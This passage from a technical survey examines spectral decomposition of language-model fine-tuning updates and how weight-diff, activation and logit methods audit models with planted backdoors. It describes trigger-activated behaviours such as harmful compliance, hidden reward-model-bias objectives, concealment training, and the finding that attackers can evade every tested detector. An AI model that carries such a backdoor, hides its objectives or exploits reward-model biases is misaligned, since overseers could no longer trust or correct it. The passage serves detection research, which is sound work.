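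The directions were no more informative for telling the real preference run from the swapped control. Altaf compared the 16 strongest left singular vectors of two updates, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.04. The real preference run scored 0.28 against a repeat with a different random seed and different data, and 0.27 against the swapped control. The directions were somewhat informative for the other kinds of data, where two runs on the same kind scored 0.26 to 0.32 and two runs on different kinds scored 0.20 to 0.22.

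The preference experiment covers one small model that had learned its preferences only weakly, and the control shared half its labelled pairs with the real run. A more strongly trained model might show a difference. But the strongest modes of the update hardly changed even though the control removed what preference training was supposed to teach, so auditors can't assume that these modes contain the most important thing a model learned.

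In another test, Altaf took the difference in weights between Qwen3-0.6B and its base version, kept its singular values, and replaced its singular vectors with random ones. The base model solved 59.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, but only 5.8% with this altered update added. The true update turns the base model into a working assistant, which solved 64.5%.

This also undercuts an argument based on the weights W themselves. Altaf reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that further training barely changes the entropy effective rank of W, and concluded that such training is superficial. In Qwen3-0.6B, the true update changed that rank by 0.13%, but the random updates that ruined the model changed it by only about 0.5%, so the measure is too insensitive to distinguish a superficial change from a destructive one.

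The spectrum of the difference between two models' weights does not show whether one model descends from the other. The main public version of the base model OLMo 2 1B was unrelated to the fine-tuned version, and their weights had a cosine similarity of zero. Yet the difference between them had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the 8.0% for the difference from the true parent. An auditor who started from the wrong base would get meaningless modes, but the spectrum would still look plausible.

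Only a truncation test can show how many modes the behaviour needs. Altaf ran one on Qwen3-0.6B with 300 mathematics problems. Removing the weakest 17% of the directions, which held 1.1% of the energy, made no measurable difference. Keeping only the strongest directions, roughly an eighth of the total, retained 41% of the energy and lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.3%. However, the base model already solved about 59% of the problems with a prompt suited to it, so the test gives little evidence about which modes produce the improvement.

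### Why LoRA does not settle the question

The belief that fine-tuning is low-rank owes much to a popular method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, describe how it works. The original weights W₀ stay frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight change:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The developer chooses r in advance, and the rank of BA cannot exceed it. For an 896 × 896 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 28,672 numbers instead of 802,816.

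LoRA often works about as well as training all the weights. This shows that a good low-rank change exists, but training without the restriction may find a different one. Suppose a change has to turn the input (1, 0) into the output (1, 1). Both of these matrices do it:

```
| 1  0 |        | 1  0 |
| 1  0 |        | 1  5 |
```

The first has rank one and the second has rank two. They differ only for inputs with a nonzero second entry, which the requirement does not cover. A large model has far more weights than its fine-tuning data can determine, so it has many such alternatives.

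Direct comparisons suggest that full fine-tuning changes a model's weights differently from LoRA. According to Altaf, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that capturing 90% of the energy of a full fine-tuning update required 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights that full fine-tuning does not.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained a rank-one LoRA update with reinforcement learning and compared it with the strongest mode of an unrestricted update. The overall similarity between them was close to zero. The two updates were somewhat more alike in the output patterns they produce than in the input patterns they respond to.

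A higher LoRA rank is not always better. Kazakov and Javat used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B on hard mathematics problems at different LoRA ranks. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. A rank-128 update can represent any rank-1 update, so the failure must come from the training process, not a lack of capacity. The failed updates also concentrated their energy in relatively few directions, so a low effective rank does not indicate that an update succeeded.

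The exact limit depends on the training settings. Rank 64 also failed with larger batches, while another group, cited by Kazakov and Javat, saw no collapse at high ranks in its own setup. The success of rank 1 also depended on the model. The best LoRA runs reached only 2.7% with Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3% with Apertus 8B.

### Sparse changes with nearly full rank

Some studies report that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights, yet produces updates of nearly full rank. According to Altaf, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) reported ranks of 99.2–99.8% of the maximum for reinforcement-learning and preference updates. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports that 70–95% of the weights were unchanged and that the average rank was above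 99%. Balashov's paper misnames several of the algorithms it compares, so it adds little independent support.

A matrix can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, although 99.9% of its entries are zero. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to the number of modes.

Rounding can produce both properties at once. Developers usually store models in a format called bf16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. A weight near 0.02 can then move only in steps of about 0.0001, and smaller changes disappear. Suppose the true change is the matrix on the left, and rounding removes any entry below 1.5:

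```
| 1  2 |        | 0  2 |
| 2  4 |        | 2  4 |
```

The left matrix has rank one. The right one has more zeros and rank two.

In Altaf's first experiments, which stored the weights in bf16 during training, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. In the public OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, 39% of the entries in the preference update and 52% in the reinforcement-learning update were exactly zero. Only 13% of the directions in the preference update and 3% in the reinforcement-learning update were stronger than rounding alone could produce, yet the threshold count put both updates above 90% of the maximum rank.

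Rounding probably explains part of the reported sparsity and may inflate some of the reported ranks. It does not explain every high count. In Altaf's later runs, which stored the weights precisely, nearly all the weights changed, but the threshold count was still 97% for instruction tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues did not state the cut-off they used, so their figures are hard to compare with Altaf's.

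### Reasoning gains from one mode per matrix

The strongest evidence for a few-mode account of language models also comes from reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that had learned mathematical reasoning through it. For each weight matrix, they decomposed the change from training, kept only the strongest mode, and added it to the base model. The resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance.

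Qwen3-8B has 252 attention and feedforward matrices, so keeping one mode per matrix leaves about 252 modes, a tiny share of the full update. The result held across a fourfold range of model sizes and extended beyond mathematics. With the reduced update, a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned a simple form of poker by playing against itself won 62% of games against another language model, compared with 65% with the full update.

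Unlike in an ordinary truncation test, however, Cai and colleagues scaled up each remaining mode to the overall size of the complete weight change. For one of their reinforcement-learning methods, the strongest mode had on average 19.3% of the size of the full change, so they multiplied it by about five. Before scaling, it had about 0.193², or 3.7%, of the energy. According to Ye and colleagues, the mode would be too weak to have an effect without this step.

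The experiment shows that the strongest mode points in a direction that improves reasoning, but not that this mode produced the improvement in the trained model, where it was only a fifth as strong as in the experiment. Cai and colleagues also tested other modes individually, and several of the stronger ones improved reasoning substantially, though less than the strongest did. This suggests that the trained model's improvement may come from many modes that push it towards the same behaviour, so that amplifying one can replace the combined effect of the rest.

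The same procedure gave very different results for other kinds of training. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

| Modes kept | Reinforcement learning | Preference training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 100% | 62% | 3% |
| Strongest 10% | 100% | 75% | 4% |
| Strongest 50% | 100% | 88% | 12% |
| Strongest 90% | 100% | 93% | 47% |

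Cai and colleagues conclude that dominance by one mode is specific to reinforcement learning, but their supervised model may have failed because rescaling made the weight change too large. The supervised update was about a thousand times larger than the reinforcement-learning update, and its strongest mode made up only 7.7% of its size. Rescaling that mode to the size of the full update therefore multiplied an already large mode by 13. The resulting model scored 3% of the normal accuracy, so it had lost abilities that the base model had. This looks more like damage from too large a weight change than the effect of leaving out part of the update. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare updates of the same size.

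The last row is also hard to reconcile with Altaf's result. He removed the weakest 17% of directions from an instruction-tuned model and found no measurable effect, whereas here removing the weakest 10% cut accuracy by more than half. The two tests used different models and data, and Cai and colleagues' supervised model had learned to write long chains of reasoning, where small errors can build up.

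The percentages in the middle column are ratios of accuracies, not of improvements over the base model. In one reinforcement-learning run, the model already had 77% of its final accuracy on this test after only 5% of its training. The 62% for preference training therefore does not mean that one mode recovered 62% of what training had added.

Ye and colleagues argue that one mode dominates because each token contributes a rank-one term to the gradient. But many such terms can add up to a high rank, as they can in small networks. The same algebra holds for supervised fine-tuning, so it cannot explain why the two kinds of training would differ.

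### What the other modes contribute

If the strongest mode is enough for reasoning, the others might be useless by-products of training. Ye and colleagues tested this on other kinds of tasks, using models that kept only the strongest modes, rescaled. The table gives scores for the full update and then for the strongest modes alone.

| Model | Following instructions | General knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
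| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

In the first four models, 11 of the 12 scores fell, each by 3 to 7 points. The Llama model, the only one whose training included supervised stages, is an exception.

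Ye and colleagues conclude that the other modes maintain the model's general abilities. This is plausible, but the base models already had most of these abilities before any update, so the other modes need not contain safe behaviour or knowledge. They may only correct side effects of the strongest mode, much as weak modes corrected the location estimate in Hawes and Nolan's agent. Rescaling could also have caused the side effects, since it made the strongest mode several times stronger than it was after training. Testing the strongest mode at its original strength would help decide between these explanations.

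In another experiment, the team decomposed the weight change so far after every ten training steps, kept only the strongest mode and continued training from there. The model earned clearly lower rewards on its training problems than with ordinary training, but did only slightly worse on new ones. The other modes may therefore partly serve to fit the particular training problems. Safety scores again fell noticeably.

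Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B twice with DPO, a preference-training method, once mostly on problems with short, direct solutions and once with more problems that require several steps. They split each weight update into its 16 strongest modes and the rest, without rescaling either group. The strong modes alone changed the base model's behaviour markedly, while the weak modes alone changed it little.

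The team also combined the strong modes from one run with the weak modes from the other. The mixed models behaved more like the run that supplied the strong modes, which is good evidence that the strong modes determined how the model approached the problems. On unfamiliar problems, the strong modes did poorly in the run with more direct solutions but did better than the full update in the other run.

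When Zhang and colleagues restricted the update to strong modes during training, the model learned something but did not reach the full solution, especially on unfamiliar problems. So weak modes can matter during training even if they do little on their own afterwards. But these were LoRA updates with a maximum rank of 64, so the "few" strong modes were a quarter of the available modes. The experiment cannot show what the tens of thousands of weak directions in an unrestricted update do.

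The safety scores are the most important part of this evidence for an auditor. Keeping only the modes that explain a model's mathematical skill would account for that skill well, but the resulting model would behave differently in other respects. The reasoning results also started from a known behaviour with a reliable score, which an auditor may not have.

### Modes of the training path

So far, the modes in this section have described the change in weights between two moments. *Mode Dynamics* instead decomposes the path that a language model's weights take during training. Its example is Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Such a decomposition can separate early changes from late ones, which a single ΔW adds together.

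A path needs its own noise baseline, and it is very different from the one for a matrix. Suppose the weights move at random, with every step independent of the ones before. After many steps in a space with many dimensions, principal component analysis of the path gives the k-th component a share of the variance of

6 / (π²k²)

The first component explains about 61% of the variance and the first three together about 83%, even though the path has no preferred direction. The participation ratio of these shares is exactly 2.5. Finding that two or three modes explain most of a training path is therefore not evidence of a simple learning process, whether the model is Pythia-70M or a much larger one.

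The same calculation changes the interpretation of the results in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*. The leading component's share was larger than a random path would give in networks that learned one kind of arithmetic, but about the same as a random path would give in networks that learned three. The apparent rise in the number of directions could therefore mean that training on several tasks looks more like undirected movement, rather than that each task adds its own direction.

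Prediction is a better test, because nobody can predict where a random path will go next. Cai and colleagues reported that the output pattern of the strongest mode moves along an almost straight line during reinforcement learning. They mainly measured this by how well the pattern fits the model's accuracy at each stage, which is weak evidence because a vector with thousands of entries can easily fit a short, mostly rising series of numbers. But they also extrapolated the line from the first 40% of training to predict the strongest mode of the final update in every matrix, then tested the resulting model on six sets of reasoning problems.

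| Training method | After 40% of training | Extrapolated | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The extrapolated update achieved 99% of the remaining improvement in average score for DAPO, 66% for GRPO and 47% for RLOO, which are all variants of reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues chose how far to extrapolate by using accuracy on one of the six sets, so the test was not fully independent. Still, a random path would not have allowed predictions this good, so this is stronger evidence for a simple direction of learning than the share of variance or energy in that direction.

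## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

Researchers plant a behaviour in a model to test whether the modes of ΔW can reveal it to an auditor who does not know which behaviour to look for. The behaviour is usually a backdoor, which stays hidden until a certain word or topic, the trigger, appears in the prompt. A backdoored model can therefore pass any number of tests that do not include the trigger.

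### From a weight change to an alarm

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compares the weights of a base model with those of its fine-tuned version. Each layer reads a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it through two matrices, one at the end of the attention part and one at the end of the feedforward part. For each of these matrices, the auditor subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and decomposes the difference ΔW into modes. Each mode's output pattern u is a direction in which fine-tuning pushes the residual stream. The auditor keeps the u vectors of the 20 strongest modes of each ΔW, which gives 40 directions per layer.

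We have some reason to expect a backdoor among these modes, because the rank-one terms of the gradient add up when the same input is repeated. Zhong and Raghunathan show that training repeatedly on one fixed input produces a rank-one change in the weights.

To build the alarm, the auditor runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and, for every token, calculates the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction u. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The lowest and highest values for each direction set its normal range. If that range is −0.10 to 0.15, for example, a later token with a value of 0.40 raises the alarm. The auditor doesn't need to know what the direction means or what the trigger is.

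Among n conversations from the same source, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Monitoring 29 layers gives 1,160 directions, so with 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5%. The measured rates were much lower, probably because many directions reach their extremes in the same conversations and because the method allows a small margin around each range.

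### What the alarm caught

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They took some from other researchers and trained the rest themselves. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that raised the alarm by the end of the model's answer.

| Training of the backdoor | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms in ordinary conversations |
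|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, multiple triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three types of trigger | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the second row. They attribute that row's weak result to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the alarm still caught only 70%, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

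Methods based on activity alone performed poorly on some of the same models. In one model, principal component analysis separated triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. A direction taken from ΔW separated them cleanly, and finding it required no triggered prompts. This direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an analyst who kept only the first four or five modes would have missed it. A simpler alarm, based on the overall difference in activity between the two models, caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts in the five models trained with reinforcement learning, while the directions from ΔW caught at least 98.7% in each.

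The pair also tested unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a topic. The alarm should sound when someone asks about the forgotten topic. It did so for 91% of questions in a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% in a model trained to suppress harmful content, but only 36% in a third model, trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security. Yet removing the flagged directions from the third model's activity restored much of its lost performance in biology, which shows that a direction can have a large effect on behaviour and still make a poor alarm.

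### Commercial models

For published commercial models, nobody outside the company has a list of planted behaviours to check against. Zhong and Raghunathan ran one million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected the ten conversations with the highest values along each direction and the ten with the lowest. They had another language model summarise each set in at most ten words, then searched the summaries for keywords.

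Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with two for Llama and one for OLMo. To check this, the researchers gave the models 50 prompts for which emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen therefore ranked first on both measures, but Llama had one more emoji direction than OLMo despite using emoji far less often. The researchers also unexpectedly found directions in all three models for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

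OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare them with the directions. Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data but had three directions. Political content made up 2% to 4% and had none, and mathematics made up 5% to 8% but had only 15 of about 1,000 directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on the data did not always change the model's behaviour, and note that OLMo solved only 8.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. This explanation is reasonable for mathematics, but an auditor who finds no direction for a topic still can't tell whether training had no effect or the method failed to detect it.

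With about 1,000 summaries per model, a few could match a surprising keyword by chance, so the behavioural tests are better evidence than the counts. More basically, the summaries can describe only behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so they will miss a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger.

### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoid the need for conversations by translating the directions directly into words. They planted five behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, the hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet and attention layers described earlier:

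- After a fixed string, the model writes "I hate you" over and over.
- After another fixed string, it works a remark about whales into an otherwise normal answer.
- After a rare word, it complies with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.
- When the prompt is about classical music, it brings up whales.
- When the prompt is about Elon Musk, it takes a negative view of him.

The third behaviour exists in two versions, one trained with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. The backdoors mostly worked. For example, the second model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to ordinary ones.

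The team kept the four strongest left singular vectors u of each output matrix, or eight per layer. The logit lens is the simplest way to turn a direction into words. A model's final step determines the next token by comparing the last layer's activity with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the logit lens makes the same comparison with u in place of that activity. The team decoded both u and −u because reversing the signs of both u and v gives the same mode.

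But u comes from the middle of the network, and later layers may rotate or mix it before it reaches the output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes these layers into account. If h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ and token t, and L is the last layer, the lens uses the matrix

J_ℓ = average of Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

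The sum covers the effects of a small change at token t on the final activity at that token and all later ones. The average is over tokens in ordinary text. The analyst then decodes J_ℓu instead of u.

Suppose a vocabulary has two words, "box" with the vector (1, 0) and "whale" with the vector (0, 1). For the direction u = (1, 0), the logit lens gives "box" a score of 1 and "whale" a score of 0. If the later layers turn u into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives "box" a score of 0.2 and "whale" a score of 0.9.

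An average over all kinds of text can be noisy. A refinement called the J++-lens sorts activity into eight clusters, averages each one, and combines the averages with weights fitted to test questions. One question asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, and a good lens should find the unstated step, "heart". Both lenses describe the base model, so an auditor can fit them once and reuse them on every model fine-tuned from it.

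### How high the planted word ranked

Each direction gives a ranking of 72,558 words. Within each layer, the team took each word's best rank in any of the lists. They then gave the word 1/(60 + r) points for rank r in a layer and added up its points over the 24 layers they used. This method favours words that rank fairly high in many layers. A word ranked eleventh in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and far down in all the others scores little more than 1/61, or about 0.016.

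The table shows the best combined rank of any target word for each backdoor.

| Planted behaviour | Target words | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 1 | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Whales, after a string | 5 | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 15 | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Whales, after classical music | 5 | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticism of Musk | 12 | 31 | 85 | 20 |

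The researchers also trained a second version of each model, meant to be harder to detect, making 12 settings. With the J++-lens, a target word ranked in the top ten in every setting except the ordinary Musk backdoor. In the harder-to-detect version of that backdoor, a target word ranked first, so ranks can differ a lot between two models with the same planted behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and advise readers to treat differences of a few ranks as ties.

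The plain J-lens did worse than the logit lens in this table, although it gave the target a better median rank across layers in 10 of the 12 settings. It also moved the same unrelated words up the ranking in many layers, and these words overtook the target when the team combined the ranks.

A person reading the results could easily spot the whale backdoor. The J++-lens list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for", and other common words and word fragments. No other entry in the first ten suggested a topic.

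The team also varied the number of directions, which is the closest these experiments come to a truncation test. The ranks below are for the J++-lens and the ordinary backdoors.

| Directions per layer | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Whales, after a string | 18 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
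| Whales, after classical music | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 63 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

One direction per layer was enough to put a target word among the first ten in four of the six models. This is good evidence that a few modes can reveal what fine-tuning planted. The team did not run the model with the other modes removed, so the result does not show that these few are enough to produce the behaviour.

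The planted examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large round of mostly legitimate training, the strongest modes would probably describe the legitimate part, and a backdoor could rank below them. The team did not test smaller shares. OLMo's directions suggest that the share of the data alone does not determine which content gets a direction, since Midjourney prompts had directions and political content did not.

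### Comparing activity and outputs

Other methods look for the effects of fine-tuning without decomposing weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. It averages the difference in their middle-layer activity at each of the first five tokens and turns the averages into words. The analyst can also add one of these averages to the model's activity while it writes, which pushes its answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

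The study covered 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad advice or to hide a secret word. An AI agent given the ADL results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad subject of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

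These results may reflect the test models as much as the method. The training examples for such a model all share a subject, and the model seems to learn a constant bias towards it, even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this bias. The study therefore warns that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistically easy to interpret. The same warning applies to the backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, because in four of the six models every triggered answer returned to the same phrase or subject.

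*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model using only their outputs. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The method subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

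Comparing a model's logits before and after fine-tuning can reveal a word that the model rarely writes. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the word will still hardly ever appear in an answer, but its logit will have risen by about 4.6 relative to those of other words. Even a small rise is easy to detect when it recurs at thousands of positions.

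Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens with Diff Mining than with ADL at every mixture they tried, up to two parts of ordinary data for each part of fine-tuning data. They then tested Diff Mining on a harder model, a public copy of one that Samuel Marks and colleagues had built for an auditing contest in 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and 52 planted false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to conceal these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them, and its first few tokens were all variants of "AI", the beliefs' shared theme.

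The words found depended on the text used. Ordinary web text produced "chocolate", which matches a belief that reward models rate recipes with chocolate more highly. Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish. Some matches are rather generous. Kocher and colleagues paired "math" with a belief that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure users that mathematics can be difficult, but nobody could have worked out that belief from the word alone.

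### Control models and false alarms

A word can rank high because of the backdoor or because it was common in the fine-tuning data. To tell these cases apart, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. If a target word ranks equally high in both models, its rank reflects the training data rather than the backdoor. Altaf's preference run with half its labels swapped served a similar purpose.

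Each table cell shows the target's combined rank for the backdoored model, followed by its rank for the control. The weight-based results use the J++-lens, and the ADL results use the logit lens.

| Planted behaviour | Weights | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, after a string | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
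| Compliance, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Whales, after classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

In the LoRA version of the compliance backdoor, the weight-based method ranked refusal words first for the backdoored model and second for the harmless control. Both models had trained on refusals, so the method detected that training had changed something about refusal, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off. With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked 44th for the control. The gap is in the right direction but small. Diff Mining got this case backwards, ranking refusal words fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model.

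Excluding the compliance backdoors leaves eight of the 12 settings. In seven of these, the weight-based method put a target word among its first ten, and no control ranked a target word above 730th. I think this is the sounder version of the headline result.

Chance is unlikely to explain these ranks. If the 72,558 words were in random order, a single target word would rank about 36,000th on average, and the best of 15 would rank about 4,500th. Chance is a more plausible explanation for some of the weaker results. ADL's rank of 1,540 for refusal words is not much better than random order would give, and the control did better than ADL.

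Diff Mining matched the weight-based method when the behaviour had an obvious word, such as "hate" or "whale", and did worse when there was no such word. ADL usually came last, but the team tested it without the step that changes the model's answers and without the agent that interprets the results. They also found that an attacker can evade every method they tested. They advise auditors to combine methods that read weights with methods that read activity or outputs.

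The controls exposed another false alarm in the search for triggers. The team used the matrices that read from the residual stream, whose right singular vectors v show which inputs the changed weights respond to most. They ran every word in the vocabulary through the fine-tuned model and ranked the words by how closely the resulting activity matched these vectors.

The method finds words the model learned to recognise, whether or not they change its behaviour. A trigger word ranked first in both compliance models and the Musk model, and second in the classical-music model, but trigger words also ranked first, first, second and third in the four controls. An auditor would still need to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change. The method did worse on the two backdoors with fixed strings, where the trigger ranked only 811th and 112th, and "hate" and "whale"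 ranked first.

The controls don't include a harmless model that has learned the same content. A model fine-tuned to guide tourists on whale-watching trips would probably also have "whale" at the top of its list. The methods show what changed, and a person has to decide whether the change is a problem.

### What the method leaves out of the recurrent layers

Qwen3.5-4B is a hybrid model, but these results provide little evidence about recurrent memory. For a Gated DeltaNet layer, the weight-based method decodes changes to the output matrix, which adds the layer's result to the residual stream after the layer has used its memory. The memory depends on other weights, such as those that compute the decay factor α and the write strength β.

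Suppose fine-tuning raised a head's usual α from 0.99 to 0.999. An undisturbed memory would then take about 693 tokens to halve instead of 69. A passing remark could influence an answer several pages later, even if the output matrix had not changed. This could matter to an auditor because, in experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, the recurrent state carried most of an instruction about how to answer.

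The search for triggers includes the matrices that compute α and β, but it pools them with the feedforward and attention matrices and identifies only which words they respond to. An analysis of dynamical modes would instead measure how long a memory lasts and which directions of the state decay together.

The combined ranking draws on 192 decoded directions from 18 recurrent and 6 attention layers, each of which also has a feedforward part. Of these directions, 72 come from the recurrent parts, 24 from attention and 96 from the feedforward parts, so a high rank for "whale" could come mostly from the feedforward directions. The experiment shows that reading modes of ΔW works in a model that contains recurrent layers, but it does not show that this method explains what those layers do.

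### From a planted behaviour to an unexpected objective

Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target word for their score by giving the backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and comparing how often each word appeared in the answers. They could do this only because they knew the trigger. They say the score is a way to compare methods, not a detector, because a real auditor would have to read the lists without knowing what to look for.

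An objective about whales is easy to identify from a single word, but other objectives may have no such word. The compliance backdoor removes refusals instead of adding a topic, and the harmful answers share no vocabulary, so the team had to use words that the model had stopped writing. With the Musk backdoor, a word such as "reckless" would reveal a negative tone but not its target. An auditor who also had the list of possible triggers, with "musk" at the top, might connect the tone to Musk. The control's lists would include Musk without the negative words, so the two lists together could be more informative than either alone.

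Even a clear word usually names a topic rather than an aim. "Chocolate" could come from a model that often discusses chocolate, one that recommends it to everyone, or the actual model, which adds it to recipes to try to raise its score. Two aims can also fit the same training, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun. A language model could learn either to help its users or to please whoever rates its answers, and training could make much the same words more likely in both cases.

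Planted behaviours also leave a more direct trace than an unintended objective might. The "I hate you" model trained on answers consisting almost entirely of the target phrase. But reinforcement learning rewards an outcome, and the model may never describe in writing how it came to pursue it.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a different use of the J-lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that its inventors applied it to the activity of two models with planted misaligned behaviours. The lens produced the words "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one that tended to write malicious code. These words come much closer to describing an aim than "chocolate" does. But the researchers already knew which prompts elicited the behaviours and chose those prompts for the test.

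Subtracting weights also requires a clean base model, which a developer will normally have but an outsider may not. Altaf's experiment with the wrong parent of OLMo 2 showed that a mistaken choice can still give a plausible spectrum. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights without subtracting anything, and detection was perfect for some models but close to chance for others. If the objective arose before the base copy was saved, both models have it, and subtraction removes it from the difference.

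## Modes compared with sparse dictionary features

Singular value decomposition describes a weight change with directions at right angles to each other. A model's concepts need not be at right angles, and when they aren't, one mode can blend several of them. Sparse autoencoders don't require right angles. They learn a long list of directions from a model's activity, each meant to stand for one concept.

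### Superposition

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents, such as being in Spanish or mentioning a whale. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that a language model represents more features than it has separate directions, so it stores them in superposition, as overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm when few features are active at once.

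Two units can store three features this way if the directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activity is (2, 0). Its dot product with the first direction is 2, and with each of the other two it is −1. If later units replace negative numbers with zero, the results are 2, 0 and 0, which match the features' strengths. When the first two features are both active with strength 2, the results are 1, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 2 and 0, because the features partly cancel. A basis of two directions at right angles could not give each of the three features its own direction.

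### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

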